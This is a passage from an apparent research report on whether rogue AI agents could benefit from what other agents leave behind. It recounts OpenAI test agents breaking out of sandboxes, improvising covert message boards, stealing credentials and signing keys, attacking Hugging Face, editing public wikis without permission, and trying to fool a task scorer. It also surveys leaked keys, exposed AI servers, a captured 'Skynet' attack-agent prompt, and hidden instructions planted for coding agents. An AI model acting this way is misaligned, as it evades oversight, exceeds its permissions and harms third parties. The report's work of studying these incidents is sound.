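The two agents should run on models from different developers and use different surrounding software. They should have no shared files, no way to send messages, and no instructions that mention another agent. The second agent should get the same time and computing budget in every condition. Repeating the test with two agents from the same family would show how much their similarity affects the results.

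If the second agent succeeds more often on abandoned networks than on clean ones, the first agent's activity helped it. Researchers can't make this comparison between *p*₁ and *p*₀ from real incidents. A lower success rate would mean that damage outweighed any help. The occupied network matters most for agents that need a GPU, since a model that fills a GPU's memory leaves no room for another model. The second agent might do well on the abandoned network and badly on the occupied one, even with the same passwords available on both.

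Leftovers may let the second agent succeed slowly in runs it would otherwise have failed. An average time based only on successful runs could then suggest that leftovers slow the agent down. It would be safer to count failed runs in the total and compare the share of runs that succeeded within one hour, two hours and so on.

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose the success rate on a clean network is 33%, as with Qwen3.6-27B in Palisade's test, and leftovers raise it to 57%. Researchers would need about 64 runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If leftovers raised the rate only to 43%, researchers would need about 370 runs in each condition. Palisade ran more than 1,000 experiments, so even the larger test looks feasible on small networks.

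Those runs would have to start from networks left behind by many different first agents. If the researchers saved one abandoned network and sent 64 agents into it, they would learn mostly about that one visit rather than about leftovers in general. Leftovers would look very valuable if the first agent had saved an administrator password in an obvious place, and worthless if it had cleaned up after itself.

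Researchers should also vary the first agent's task, telling some agents to break in, like the worm, and giving others routine jobs like those in Irregular's tests, because most agents do ordinary work and may leave different things behind. To find out which leftovers matter, researchers could add versions of the abandoned network with only the passwords removed, and others with only the other changes undone.

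Some of the networks should have an owner, real or simulated, who changes passwords and repairs machines on a schedule and responds to alarms. Without one, every password would keep working, and the experiment would exaggerate how much the second agent gains from what the first left behind. The researchers could send in the second agent an hour, a day or a week after the first had stopped, and measure how quickly the advantage disappears.

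Another group of agents could start on the clean network with a small budget and a simulated shop that sells hosting. If all the groups used the same models and had the same goal, such as keeping a model running for a week, researchers could directly compare buying resources with scavenging them. They could also work out how much money an agent would need to do as well as one that had found resources left behind by another agent.

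## The OpenAI agent incidents of May to July 2026

Between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was training or testing began leaving messages for one another in places built for other purposes, and some of them later broke into Hugging Face. The agents clearly helped one another, but mostly through conversation, so the incidents are a poor guide to how agents might help one another unintentionally. The closest thing to unintended help was an event on 19 July.

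Most of the detail comes from two reports dated 26 August. One is OpenAI's technical report on its own agents. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

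| Date in 2026 | What agents did | Place on the four-step scale |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | Wrote a stray file to a shared store of software packages | Leftover, with no known user |
| 12 May | Left a note there asking for a missing file | Open deposit |
| 13 May | Tried a Hugging Face credential that somebody had exposed online | Common source |
| From 13 May | Found such notes, added their own and began to reply | Open deposit, then exchange |
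| 10 July | Posted 14 exposed credentials to a message board | Common source, turned into an open deposit |
| 11–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face together, sharing stolen credentials | Exchange |
| 19 July | Used a key and code that earlier agents had left in the store | Leftovers, or possibly an open deposit |

### How a stray file became a message board

OpenAI runs its test agents in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet. The agents still have to install software, so OpenAI gave them an internal package store running on a product called Artifactory. Many agents used the same login. Artifactory also doesn't separate its users' activity, so one agent could see traces of what others had fetched.

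On 8 May, an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet from files on Google Drive, which it could not reach. It tried and failed to get to the internet through the package store, but wrote a file to the store in the process. OpenAI's report begins its account with this file, although the timeline at the end lists an earlier one from 20 April. OpenAI does not report that any agent used either file.

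On 12 May an agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't get. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, so it left a note in the store asking any agent that had it to upload it. The next day another agent in the same training experiment needed the same file. This agent had some web access, and after several failed searches it tried a Hugging Face credential that somebody had exposed online.

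Other agents began finding such notes on 13 May and adding their own. By 26 May agents were reaching the internet through the store, partly by using information they had found there. OpenAI's timeline lists a confirmed two-way message on a second installation of the store on 17 June. By the end of June agents were also passing on commands, results and credentials.

OpenAI's later review of training records suggests how this kind of contact started. An agent would write a note into a shared system, often as a memory aid or to test the system. Another agent would find the note, conclude that other agents were present, and use the same place to contact them. Even a leftover note with useless contents can matter, because the finder learns that other agents are around and where to reach them. Uncoordinated agents that can all write to the same place may soon start to coordinate.

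### The board behind the Hugging Face attack

The first message board disappeared on 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the package store after an outage. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new board by the next day. They were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It includes 198 tasks that no OpenAI model has solved, and some of those may be impossible. Agents given these tasks tended to look for a way to cheat, and the store was one of the few things they could reach. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

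Late on 8 July one of these agents found that it could create folders in the store, and later realised that folder names could carry messages. It used a folder name to ask for ideas about its task. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. A smaller message board already existed elsewhere in the store, but the agent didn't know about it.

Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents on the main board between 7 and 13 July. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

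The agents were exchanging messages, so this case does not show that agents help one another without coordinating. About 63,000 of the messages shared information, asked for something or reported a result, and at least 39% of those were replies to or from a named agent. The agents also set up personal mailboxes and assigned one another work. When the founder of the board was running low on its computing budget, it sent its notes to a newcomer with the same task, and the newcomer later organised projects involving hundreds of other agents.

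The agents mostly helped one another without asking for anything in return. Wijk and colleagues found only a few trades, including one in which two agents agreed to look after each other's files in case either crashed. The researchers did not notice any agents relying on others' work without contributing. The agents ran mostly on one model and had similar tasks, so they may have had little reason to bargain. Their behavior is therefore weak evidence about whether unrelated agents with different goals would trade.

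Some of the credentials that agents shared on the board were more helpful than others. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them. OpenAI's timeline lists 14 and calls them all valid, whereas Wijk and colleagues mention two working ones. Neither report explains the difference.

Before the agent posted them, these credentials were already a common source that anyone could find by searching. Posting them saved other agents the search but probably didn't help them much beyond that. Many of the agents on the board could presumably have found some exposed Hugging Face credentials too, since agents had found some by themselves on 13 May and six more on 26 May.

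On 11 July the same agent got Hugging Face's servers to reveal a credential for the company's own systems. The credential, which no public search would have found, soon appeared on the board. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol later took a credential of this kind from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset. That agent almost certainly got further than it would have without the board.

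The discovery also drew other agents into the attack. After one agent on the board confirmed that the method worked, the share of agents there that had joined rose from about 20% to over 90%. Most wanted to find out how OpenAI would score their tasks, and thought Hugging Face might hold something useful.

### The reuse of 19 July

On 13 July agents broke into the package store itself and stole the signing key it uses to verify logins. With the key, they could forge a login that the store would accept as an administrator's.

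Six days later, in a separate test run, agents based on a different internal model found signing-key material in a part of the store that anyone with access could read without logging in. Earlier agents had left it there, along with the means to decrypt it and code for creating logins. The later agents created a new administrator login, and the store accepted it.

This comes close to the test of leftovers proposed in the last section, in which a second agent enters a network that another has abandoned. The material still worked, a different model could use it, and the earlier agents had not locked anyone else out. OpenAI doesn't describe any message that directed the later agents to the material.

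There was no comparison run without the leftovers, so nobody can say how likely these agents were to get administrator access on their own. They could have done so, since earlier agents had gained it on 26 June and again on 13 July by finding flaws in the store, and on 19 July other agents used a published Linux flaw to take control of a machine underneath it. But after OpenAI rebuilt the store on 6 July, agents did not become administrators again until 13 July, and at least one attempt failed before then. The later agents only had to find the leftover files and work out how to use them. Even if they would have succeeded anyway, the leftovers very probably saved them a lot of effort.

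It is harder to establish whether the help was incidental. Agents had been posting files for one another in the package store for days. The key was stored with ready-made code and the means to decrypt the key, which looks rather as if someone had prepared it for the next user. That would make it an open deposit.

The agent may instead have packaged the files for its own later use. The machines these agents ran on sometimes reset without warning, which erased recent work from an agent's memory, and some agents seem to have saved notes on the board to recover later. An agent trying to keep its own access would have had good reason to store everything together. OpenAI does not quote the agent's reasoning or the wording of the files, either of which might show whom the files were meant for.

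The two groups of agents may also have run on related models. OpenAI says that the model behind the reuse belongs to the same family as Astra, a model it unveiled in September, but had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. OpenAI does not say how closely the model is related to the one that drove the Hugging Face attack. The more closely related the two models are, the more easily one model's agents might guess where the other's had put things.

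Later agents also rediscovered the message board after 13 July and picked up a method the first group had invented for signing messages. The agents that reused the key might have been among them, and could then have learned about the key from old messages. Wijk and colleagues did not examine this period, so OpenAI is the only source for the account of the reuse.

The agents also had the same developer and worked in the same internal environment. An unrelated agent on the internet could not simply have opened the store and read the key. The reuse is therefore good evidence that, at least inside one company, material can outlast the agents that left it and help other agents that may have had no contact with them. It is much weaker evidence that agents from different companies would help one another in this way.

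The key also stayed useful for longer because OpenAI had not yet noticed the theft. Its monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, the day the key was reused. In the simulated worm experiment, one surviving copy that still had passwords set off a second wave of break-ins. In the OpenAI incident, a second group of agents could start again from what the first group had left, without any of the first group still running.

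### Stolen material in public places

The agents stored some data outside OpenAI's network, where strangers could have found it. From 9 to 13 July they used an account on a storage platform, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, to keep credentials, attack code and other data. An agent had found the account's leaked login in a public archive of pasted text. OpenAI began removing the publicly accessible material after the alarm of 19 July.

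They also stored stolen material on Hugging Face. One agent used a public dataset there to leave instructions for the servers it had hacked, and the servers left their results in the same dataset. That evening an agent in a separate test run read four of the result files, although it had no access to the servers. This might count as a small case of leftovers, because the files were there primarily for the first agent's own purposes and the second agent could use them. However, hundreds of agents were discussing the attack on the board at the time, so the second agent may well have known where to look.

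Other agents encrypted what they stored. One split a private 16-megabyte archive into five encrypted parts and uploaded them to a public dataset. Agents also publicly posted encrypted secrets from Hugging Face's systems, and agents in other runs downloaded and decrypted them.

Anyone who found the unencrypted files, including a criminal or another company's agent, could have used them. The encrypted files were useful only to someone with the right key, so agents that shared keys could help their own group, while outsiders would have learned only that somebody had broken in.

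OpenAI does not mention any outsider using this material. Other people's agents could have reached it more easily than they could have reached anything inside OpenAI's network, but much of it was available for only days and some was encrypted. A stranger would also have had to notice that a few of the enormous number of public datasets contained stolen credentials.

### How the agents got in one another's way

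OpenAI's staff investigated an alert on 27 June, found that agents were using the first package store as a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the test. Late on 4 July, the store stopped working because the agents had generated so much traffic. Staff then looked more closely and found that agents had made themselves administrators.

The clean-up affected all the agents. On 5 July OpenAI took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It then stopped giving new agents the shared login and blocked the routes that had led to administrator access. The replacement store contained none of the old messages. Agents that had never visited the board presumably lost the shared login too.

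The earliest agents in the records that Wijk and colleagues studied started at about 21:00 on 7 July, and an agent had reached the public internet again shortly after midnight. The agents couldn't have read how to do this on the old board, because its messages were gone. They may have found a new route unaided, but OpenAI notes that it had trained their model while the earlier board and internet access were available. Something the model learned in training could therefore have survived the clean-up.

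Agents could also harm one another on the new board. One accidentally posted under another's name on 13 July and set off an action nobody wanted. Such mix-ups led agents to start signing important messages cryptographically. Another agent complained that somebody had overwritten files it had asked everyone to leave alone. A third announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did.

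The volume of messages caused trouble too. By the evening of 9 July, the main list had reached 14 megabytes, which made it awkward for an agent to read, and mailboxes were partly a response to this. Agents also spread bad advice. One agent, hoping to learn how to trigger a reset, urged another to try something that might crash the second agent's machine. The agent that volunteered never posted again, and others warned everyone not to repeat the test.

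Agents may have wasted far more effort because of a mistaken belief about scoring. Within hours of the board's creation, they had worked out how to calculate the expected answer to any of their tasks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer. They warned newcomers about the check and spent days on ways around it. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI wasn't running such a check, so the agents could have submitted the calculated answers and received full marks.

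An agent working alone might have read the same paper and reached the same wrong conclusion, and it might never have worked out the answer. So the board gave agents what they needed to pass but also discouraged them from using it. The AI Village agents that searched for an invented contact list had a similar problem, because each newcomer took the others' belief as evidence.

At least one agent on the OpenAI board considered keeping a useful method to itself until it had finished, because someone might repair the flaw if many agents used it. Each additional user makes it more likely that the system's owner will notice the flaw.

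On 13 July Hugging Face cut off the agents' access, and the stolen credentials stopped working for those still running. By 20 July OpenAI's staff were deleting 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabling 311 parts of the package store that agents had used for messages. They later removed the store from the research environment, so later agents could not use it even for innocent tasks.

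### Message boards on public wikis

During the same months, agents were leaving messages on the open internet. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen found the messages in late August and reported them in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. Willison (2026) summarises that report and its timeline in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*.

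The agents were apparently doing timed web-research tasks and had permission to read web pages but not to post anything. Some old wiki software accepts edits through the kind of request that normally only reads a page, and the agents used this to make changes. On 11 May they made test edits on one wiki. From 24 May they left collections of links on DseWiki, a dormant German site for programmers. A moderator cleaned up on 2 June, but the activity surged on 16 June.

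Agents left answers as open deposits for others working on the same questions, and exchange began when they started replying to one another. When a moderator started deleting pages in alphabetical order, agents made copies with names beginning with ZZZ and posted a notice with the location of one. They made these pages deliberately, to keep the information available to others.

The evidence that these were OpenAI's agents is strong, though partly circumstantial. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that about half the users had names suggesting a link with OpenAI. Much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees visited the site repeatedly afterwards. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks.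 OpenAI said the German activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack.

The published counts differ mostly because they cover different periods. Willison gives about 13,000 edits for the week that began on 16 June. Seetharaman and Satter give more than 15,000 for all of DseWiki, including the earlier edits and a last burst on 1 and 2 July.

The number of other sites is less certain. *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* (Satter and Seetharaman, 9 September) compared the work of six investigators or groups. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI counted 18 previously undisclosed sites, and Von Arx's group counted 23. All the investigators Reuters spoke to agreed that there were more than ten. Besides wikis, the sites included text-storage services and link shorteners run by two universities.

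Many investigators looked for identical strings of text on several sites, while others matched usernames or unusual research questions. Reuters could not verify every site, so some identifications may be wrong. But agents that used different names or wrote about other topics would have been easy to miss, and both Yoon and Von Arx thought their totals were incomplete. "More than ten" is therefore the safest figure, and 23 is better read as one group's running total than as an upper limit.

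It is unclear how so many agents found the same obscure wiki. They may have used a web search or followed links from other sites. Willison suggests that training could have taught the model where to look, because successful visits by earlier agents would have been rewarded. This would also help explain why agents came back on 1 July, after more than a week without edits. If he is right, the earlier agents helped the later ones through the model's training as well as through the wiki pages. Agents from unrelated companies would not gain knowledge through training in this way.

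Models from different developers might independently settle on the same meeting place because they know the same things about the web. Von Arx's group asked Kimi K3, another company's model, which well-known forums, bulletin boards and early wikis would accept this kind of edit. The software behind the affected wikis came second in its list of wikis. This result is only a hint, because the researchers had already narrowed the question considerably.

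An unrelated agent could have read the wiki pages just as the researchers did. Wijk and colleagues also mention reports of improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents. Neither their paper nor the accounts of the wikis describe agents from two companies using the same board, which would be much better evidence of unrelated agents helping one another.

### Whom OpenAI told

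Anything that agents leave on someone else's website may stay there until the owner finds out, so it matters whom the developer tells and when. OpenAI reported the first flaw in the package store to its maker, JFrog, on 6 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been broken into. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and made a public statement the next day. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials that OpenAI reported to it.

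The wiki owners seem to have heard less from OpenAI. Helmut Leitner, who hosts six of the affected wikis, including DseWiki, told Reuters in early September that OpenAI had not contacted him and that DseWiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up. OpenAI did not directly answer when Reuters asked whether it was contacting site owners. It said it was reviewing its agents' activity more widely, had so far found nothing else as severe or extensive as the Hugging Face attack, and would soon publish a framework for reporting such behaviour.

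The owner of a small site who isn't warned may mistake agents' messages for ordinary spam or miss them. Most of the wiki messages were research notes rather than stolen credentials, so leaving them up did limited harm. If agents left working passwords on a neglected site, failing to warn the owner would give later visitors much longer to use them.

### What was unusual about these agents

About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had trained this model to persist at difficult tasks and to collaborate with other agents. Part of its training took place while the first message board existed. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for using improvised channels. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing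 data with other agents, rose sharply.

When 53 agents joined a board within three hours, they were doing something close to what their training had encouraged. Agents without that training might have ignored the odd folder names, or read them without replying. The remaining 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells to the public, so the behaviour wasn't confined to one experimental model. But OpenAI also trains its frontier models to communicate with one another through a special tool, so GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't reliably show how agents without such training would behave.

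The test conditions also encouraged agents to look for unusual solutions. Many agents had impossible tasks and large computing budgets, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its coding product could cut agents' attacks on infrastructure to less than 1% of the earlier rate. OpenAI has an interest in that result, but the conditions probably did make a difference, so a rate measured in ExploitGym should not be applied to agents doing everyday work.

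Even under these conditions, most agents never joined the board. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 participants were 6% of them at most. Agents with solvable tasks had less reason to explore, and some may have seen the board and kept away. But access to the same store was apparently not enough by itself to get most agents to join. Unrelated agents on the internet have far more places to look, so they would probably find what other agents left behind less often.

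Wijk and colleagues had more data than they could read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. This limitation affects some findings more than others. To check whether the collection was complete, they had AI tools try to trace 100 random messages to their authors. The tools found the exact action that produced 93 of the messages and a likely author for all but one. The counts of agents and messages are therefore fairly reliable.

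Wijk and colleagues could not tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. They think the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran. They also warn that GPT-5.6 Sol may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. By 13 July the agents had still not found the general way of fooling the scorer that they wanted.

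## Leaked keys, exposed AI servers and AI-driven attacks in the open

Agents from different companies share the public internet, though not a package store like the one OpenAI's agents used. Anyone on the internet can find working keys in published code and AI servers that require no password. Researchers have counted both, but an agent could use far fewer of them on a given day than the largest published figures suggest.

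### How many keys are exposed, and for how long

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) has the largest count of leaked credentials. The company scans new public code on GitHub for strings that look like passwords, API keys or certificates, and it found 28.65 million new ones in 2025. About 1.28 million of these were for AI services, 81% more than the year before.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) warns that GitGuardian's figures are a vendor's measurement, not a census. They depend on which strings the software recognises and how it treats duplicates, and finding a key doesn't show that it worked or that anyone misused it. GitGuardian reports a 34% rise in 2025, but its earlier figure of 23.77 million for 2024 would make the rise about 21%. The company presumably revised the old figure or changed how it counts.

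In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched about 10 million websites, as a browser had loaded them in September 2025, for keys to 14 services and checked which keys still worked. Of roughly 2 million candidates, the services confirmed 1,748 as valid, including 283 for Amazon's cloud and 181 for OpenAI. The share of valid keys was so low mainly because the search pattern for GitHub keys also matches a lot of harmless website data. Of the 1,037 strings that looked like OpenAI keys, 18% worked. The true total is certainly higher, since the researchers saw 557 types of credential and checked only those for the 14 services.

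The number of keys is a poor measure of how much access they give. The 119 working GitHub keys together opened 9,720 code repositories, but a single key opened 3,496 of those. Twenty of the keys also let their holder publish software packages, the method the Shai-Hulud worm used to spread.

The keys had been on public websites for an average of 12 months. That probably overstates how long a typical leaked key lasts, because Demir and colleagues traced only keys that still worked in September 2025. A key that its owner cancelled after two days would rarely have been in the sample.

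Owners were slow to cancel leaked keys even after a warning. Within two weeks of the researchers' emails, half of the exposures had disappeared from the websites, but the number of working keys had fallen by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. After 172 days, 660 still worked. Many owners had deleted the key from the page without cancelling it, so anyone with an old copy of the page could still use it. GitGuardian found that 64% of the valid secrets leaked on GitHub in 2022 still worked in 2026, according to a summary on daily.dev.

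### AI servers that anyone can use

An agent that needs a language model could also use somebody else's server. Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, has no built-in password check, and many owners connect it to the internet without adding one. For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned every IPv4 address (the older and more common kind of internet address) once a day from February 2025 to February 2026. Ollama answered at 152,137 addresses over the year, but at only 13,254 on an average day and 16,059 on the last day.

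Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026) reports that SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys found 175,000 Ollama servers in 130 countries, about half of them set up to take actions as well as generate text. That count is more than ten times the highest daily count in Xu and colleagues' study, so it is probably also a total built up over time.

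Half of the addresses appeared on five days or fewer, and 26.4% on only one. The servers an agent found would tend to be more dependable than this, because those that stay open for months can be found on many more days. The 10.3% of addresses seen on at least 90 days must account for at least 40% of all sightings in the daily scans, so an agent that picked an open server at random would have at least a 40% chance of getting one of them.

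About 6% of the open addresses changed each day, so an address stayed open for roughly 17 days at a stretch, close to the two weeks assumed in the earlier model of crowding. These figures count addresses, not servers, so a server that moves to a new address counts as one departure and one arrival. Some addresses presumably belong to decoys that security companies run.

Many of the servers would be of little use to a capable agent. The most common model, smollm2:135m, has only 135 million parameters and ran on about 6,400 servers a day by January 2026. A visitor can often install a better model, but only one that the hardware can run. The owners seem to pay little attention. Among servers running software versions with known flaws, at most 2.9% had been upgraded at the same address by the end of the study, so an intruder is more likely to lose a server because it went offline than because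 its owner fixed it.

### Symantec's decoy

Attackers already look for such servers. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* describes a decoy that Priti More and Susmit Yenkar of Symantec ran, which posed as an unprotected AI service. The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of internet addresses. Most requests came from people or programs looking for AI models, trying stolen keys or searching for exposed configuration files.

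According to Infosecurity Magazine, the count runs from the decoy's launch to Symantec's report of 21 October 2026. The magazine doesn't give the launch date, so the count can't be converted to a daily rate. There may also be fewer attackers than addresses, since one attacker can use many addresses.

In the summer, somebody sent the decoy the full working instructions for an attack agent, evidently expecting a real model to carry them out at its owner's expense. The instructions came with about 74 tools, including tools for finding targets, stealing databases and credentials, and controlling a botnet. In what the operators called "Skynet" mode, the model was to keep breaking into machines and installing cryptocurrency miners for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. A day later, the decoy received a script from a different address that installs mining software and seems designed for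 servers that process camera video.

The decoy recorded these requests but ran none of the tools, so it captured what the operators wanted the agent to do but didn't test whether the agent could do it. Arab 48's *قراصنة يستهدفون نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي لتحويلها إلى أدوات للهجمات الإلكترونية* (2026) points out that 100,000 was a design limit, not a count of completed actions. Symantec didn't say how many attackers sent the requests or how many real victims the agent had, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*. iXBT Live's *Вредоносный ИИ-агент научился атаковать серверы без участия человека*, which cites The Register, reports that the researchers had no evidence that anyone had used the tool in real large-scale attacks.

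This agent was doing what its operators wanted, so it was not rogue, despite TechRadar's headline. But a rogue agent that needed a model could use the same exposed servers and keys. The tools included some for finding more keys and open servers, from which Symantec inferred that the agent was meant to sustain itself, "with each compromise capable of funding the next". Acceleration would require this kind of chain. Researchers can't use a decoy to measure how many new keys each break-in yields, because a decoy gives the attacker nothing to take.

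Other companies have seen attackers do much the same. On 20 March 2026, Zenity Labs recorded an attacker sending an exposed Ollama server a 140,000-character prompt containing the instructions for Strix, a well-known AI security-testing tool. Infobae reported that the target was a working French auction site and that Zenity detected three separate operators using exposed servers between March and May. On 12 June, Sysdig saw an attacker use an exposed model to run an automated hacking tool.

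Attackers with no apparent connection use the same kind of exposed server. They are drawing on a common source rather than helping one another, and they may well be slowing one another down.

### Why a stolen key runs out

Stolen access to a commercial model is also rival, though less obviously. METR (2026) describes in unusual detail how it lost a key. In March 2026 one of its researchers was running agents on a rented cloud machine. The machine's web application, which the researcher had built with AI, had a bug that silently turned off the login check. An intruder got in, obtained a key to a developer's public models and added a login for later use.

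The intruder used about $600,000 worth of AI services over three weeks. The same amount would rent a suitable GPU for at least 34 years at Palisade's figure of $1 to $2 an hour.

METR gives several reasons for not noticing sooner. Its staff were used to heavy usage and odd error messages, and not all of them could see requests that hit the developer's rate limits on their dashboard. The developer had also given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill and no natural ceiling on spending. Once staff realised that the extra usage wasn't part of an evaluation, they traced it to the machine, shut the machine down and replaced every credential on it.

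A simple calculation shows what would have happened if several intruders had shared the key. Suppose the owner notices once unauthorised spending reaches a total of *S*, and *n* intruders each spend *r* a day. Then

the key lasts S/(nr) days, and each intruder gets S/n

METR's intruder spent about $29,000 a day for 21 days. Ten intruders each spending at that rate would have used up the same $600,000 in about two days and got $60,000 each, since extra users don't increase the total.

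In practice, detection depends on more than total spending. An agent that spent $20 a day on METR's account might never have stood out, but it would have lost access when the heavy user's spending got the key cancelled. Most owners can also spot theft from their bills. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes three developers in Mexico who usually paid $180 a month until a thief used their key for two days in February 2026. METR has since added spending alerts where it can, which reduces *S* for the next thief.

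### Using stolen access or selling it

Some thieves sell AI access instead of using it. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) reports 35,000 attack sessions from several groups on a decoy run by the authors' company, Pillar Security, over 40 days in December 2025 and January 2026. Cohen and Fogel traced one operation to a marketplace. According to Infobae, a seller using the name "Hecker" offered stolen access to more than 30 providers of AI models at far below the normal price and accepted cryptocurrency and PayPal.

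Resellers sell access to exposed servers and leaked keys. An agent could buy this access instead of finding and testing servers itself and replacing them when they close. A reseller with many keys can switch to another when an owner cancels one. Because the reseller doesn't pay for the computing power, it can charge a price that an agent with little money could afford. The published accounts don't mention a rogue agent among the customers.

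Resale lacks one of the main advantages of ordinary trade, though, because a reseller can search harder when demand rises but can't order more stolen access the way MaxiDed's merchants ordered more servers. Customers who share a stolen key also make it stop working sooner. A server that a reseller takes over has less capacity left for agents that would have found it themselves, so the market for stolen access partly competes with scavenging.

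An agent that gets cheap or free access to a stranger's model has to reveal what it is doing, and it can't easily tell whether to trust the answers. OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap* summarises a case from August 2026 in which somebody found a decoy AI server and included it in a service offering "free" AI models. A real coding agent then sent the decoy its session history, the names of its tools and the contents of a working folder. The researchers who ran the decoy did nothing with this data, but a criminal could have read it and sent back harmful instructions. Symantec obtained the "Skynet" instructions because their owners made a similar mistake.

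### The two break-ins at Trivy

Trivy is a free tool that checks software for known security flaws. Two break-ins at its GitHub repository in early 2026 look at first like the best real example of one attacker using what an AI agent had left behind.

The main first-hand account is *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) by Aqua Security, the company that maintains Trivy. In late February an attacker stole a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed this on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some. On 19 March an attacker used still-valid credentials to publish malicious versions of Trivy and two related tools, which collected passwords and keys from the organisations that ran them. The team contained the attack within about three hours, but found more tampering on 22 March.

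The blogger Stéphane Robert attributes the February break-in to hackerbot-claw, a GitHub account that described itself as autonomous and attacked seven major repositories between 21 and 28 February. iTnews' *TeamPCP hackers deface Aqua Security's internal GitHub* attributes the March attack to TeamPCP, the group whose tools the PCPJack worm removes.

Aqua doesn't establish that there were two groups. It describes a single "threat actor" who kept access after the incomplete clean-up, and doesn't mention an AI agent. In a later post, Robert also describes one attacker from late February onwards. An account's description of itself doesn't prove that an AI was running it. Even if one was, it may have been following its operator's orders.

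At least four explanations are possible, and only one of them is incidental help.

| What may have happened | Did the first intruder help the second by accident? |
|---|---|
| One attacker was behind both break-ins | No, the attacker reused its own access |
| The first intruder gave or sold the credentials to the second | No, the help was deliberate |
| The second intruder found credentials that the first had left somewhere | Yes |
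| Both intruders stole credentials separately, through the same fault | No, the fault was a common source |

Aqua's wording fits the first explanation best, but the intruder's behaviour in February is weak evidence against it. The intruder vandalised the project's front page, replaced the repository with an empty one and deleted old releases, according to isotope13's *Trivy Repository Takeover via hackerbot-claw*. Somebody who planned to use the stolen access again in March had good reason not to draw that much attention, though attackers can change their plans or act carelessly. Deciding between the explanations would require knowing where the first intruder sent the stolen credentials and who else could read them.

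The case is firmer evidence of how long stolen credentials can remain usable. Credentials from the first break-in were used in a much larger attack at least 18 days after the owner had discovered the theft and tried to replace them all. A different attacker could also have used them.

### Who filled the pool

As far as anyone knows, people set up nearly all of the exposed servers by installing Ollama and connecting it to the internet. A coding agent may have typed some of the commands, but Xu and colleagues had no way to tell how often that happened.

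Coding agents have a larger part in leaked keys. GitGuardian found that code changes made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked secrets at a rate of 3.2%, against 1.5% for all public changes on GitHub, according to daily.dev. If such changes make up a share *f* of the total, their share of the changes that leak is

3.2f/1.5 ≈ 2.1f

They would therefore have to make up about 23% of all public code changes to account for half of the leaks. They seem not to have driven the overall increase in leaks. GitGuardian counted 43% more public code changes in 2025 and 34% more secrets, so the number of secrets per change fell slightly in the year coding agents became common.

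The higher rate for Claude Code doesn't prove that the agent caused the extra leaks. GitGuardian notes that more than half of the people active on GitHub in 2025 had made their first contribution that year. If newcomers rely more on coding agents and are also more careless with keys, changes made with an agent would leak keys more often even if the agent made no mistakes.

Sometimes the agent clearly made the mistake. In *Security post-mortem & suggestion*, a doctor building a medical app describes how Google's coding agent Antigravity put a key into the public part of the app without warning. Someone found the key and ran up about $6,700 in charges. METR's key leaked through a similar fault in an application written with AI.

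These coding agents were not rogue, but a rogue agent could still use a key that one of them exposes. Millions of people use obedient agents for programming, and those agents have probably left far more for rogue agents to find than other rogue agents have.

Attackers have also tried to make other people's agents add to the pool. Robert describes a tampered version of a Trivy add-on for programmers that carried hidden instructions telling AI agents on users' computers to write a report and upload it to a GitHub repository with a specified name. The add-on was available for about 34 hours, and no public repository with that name has turned up.

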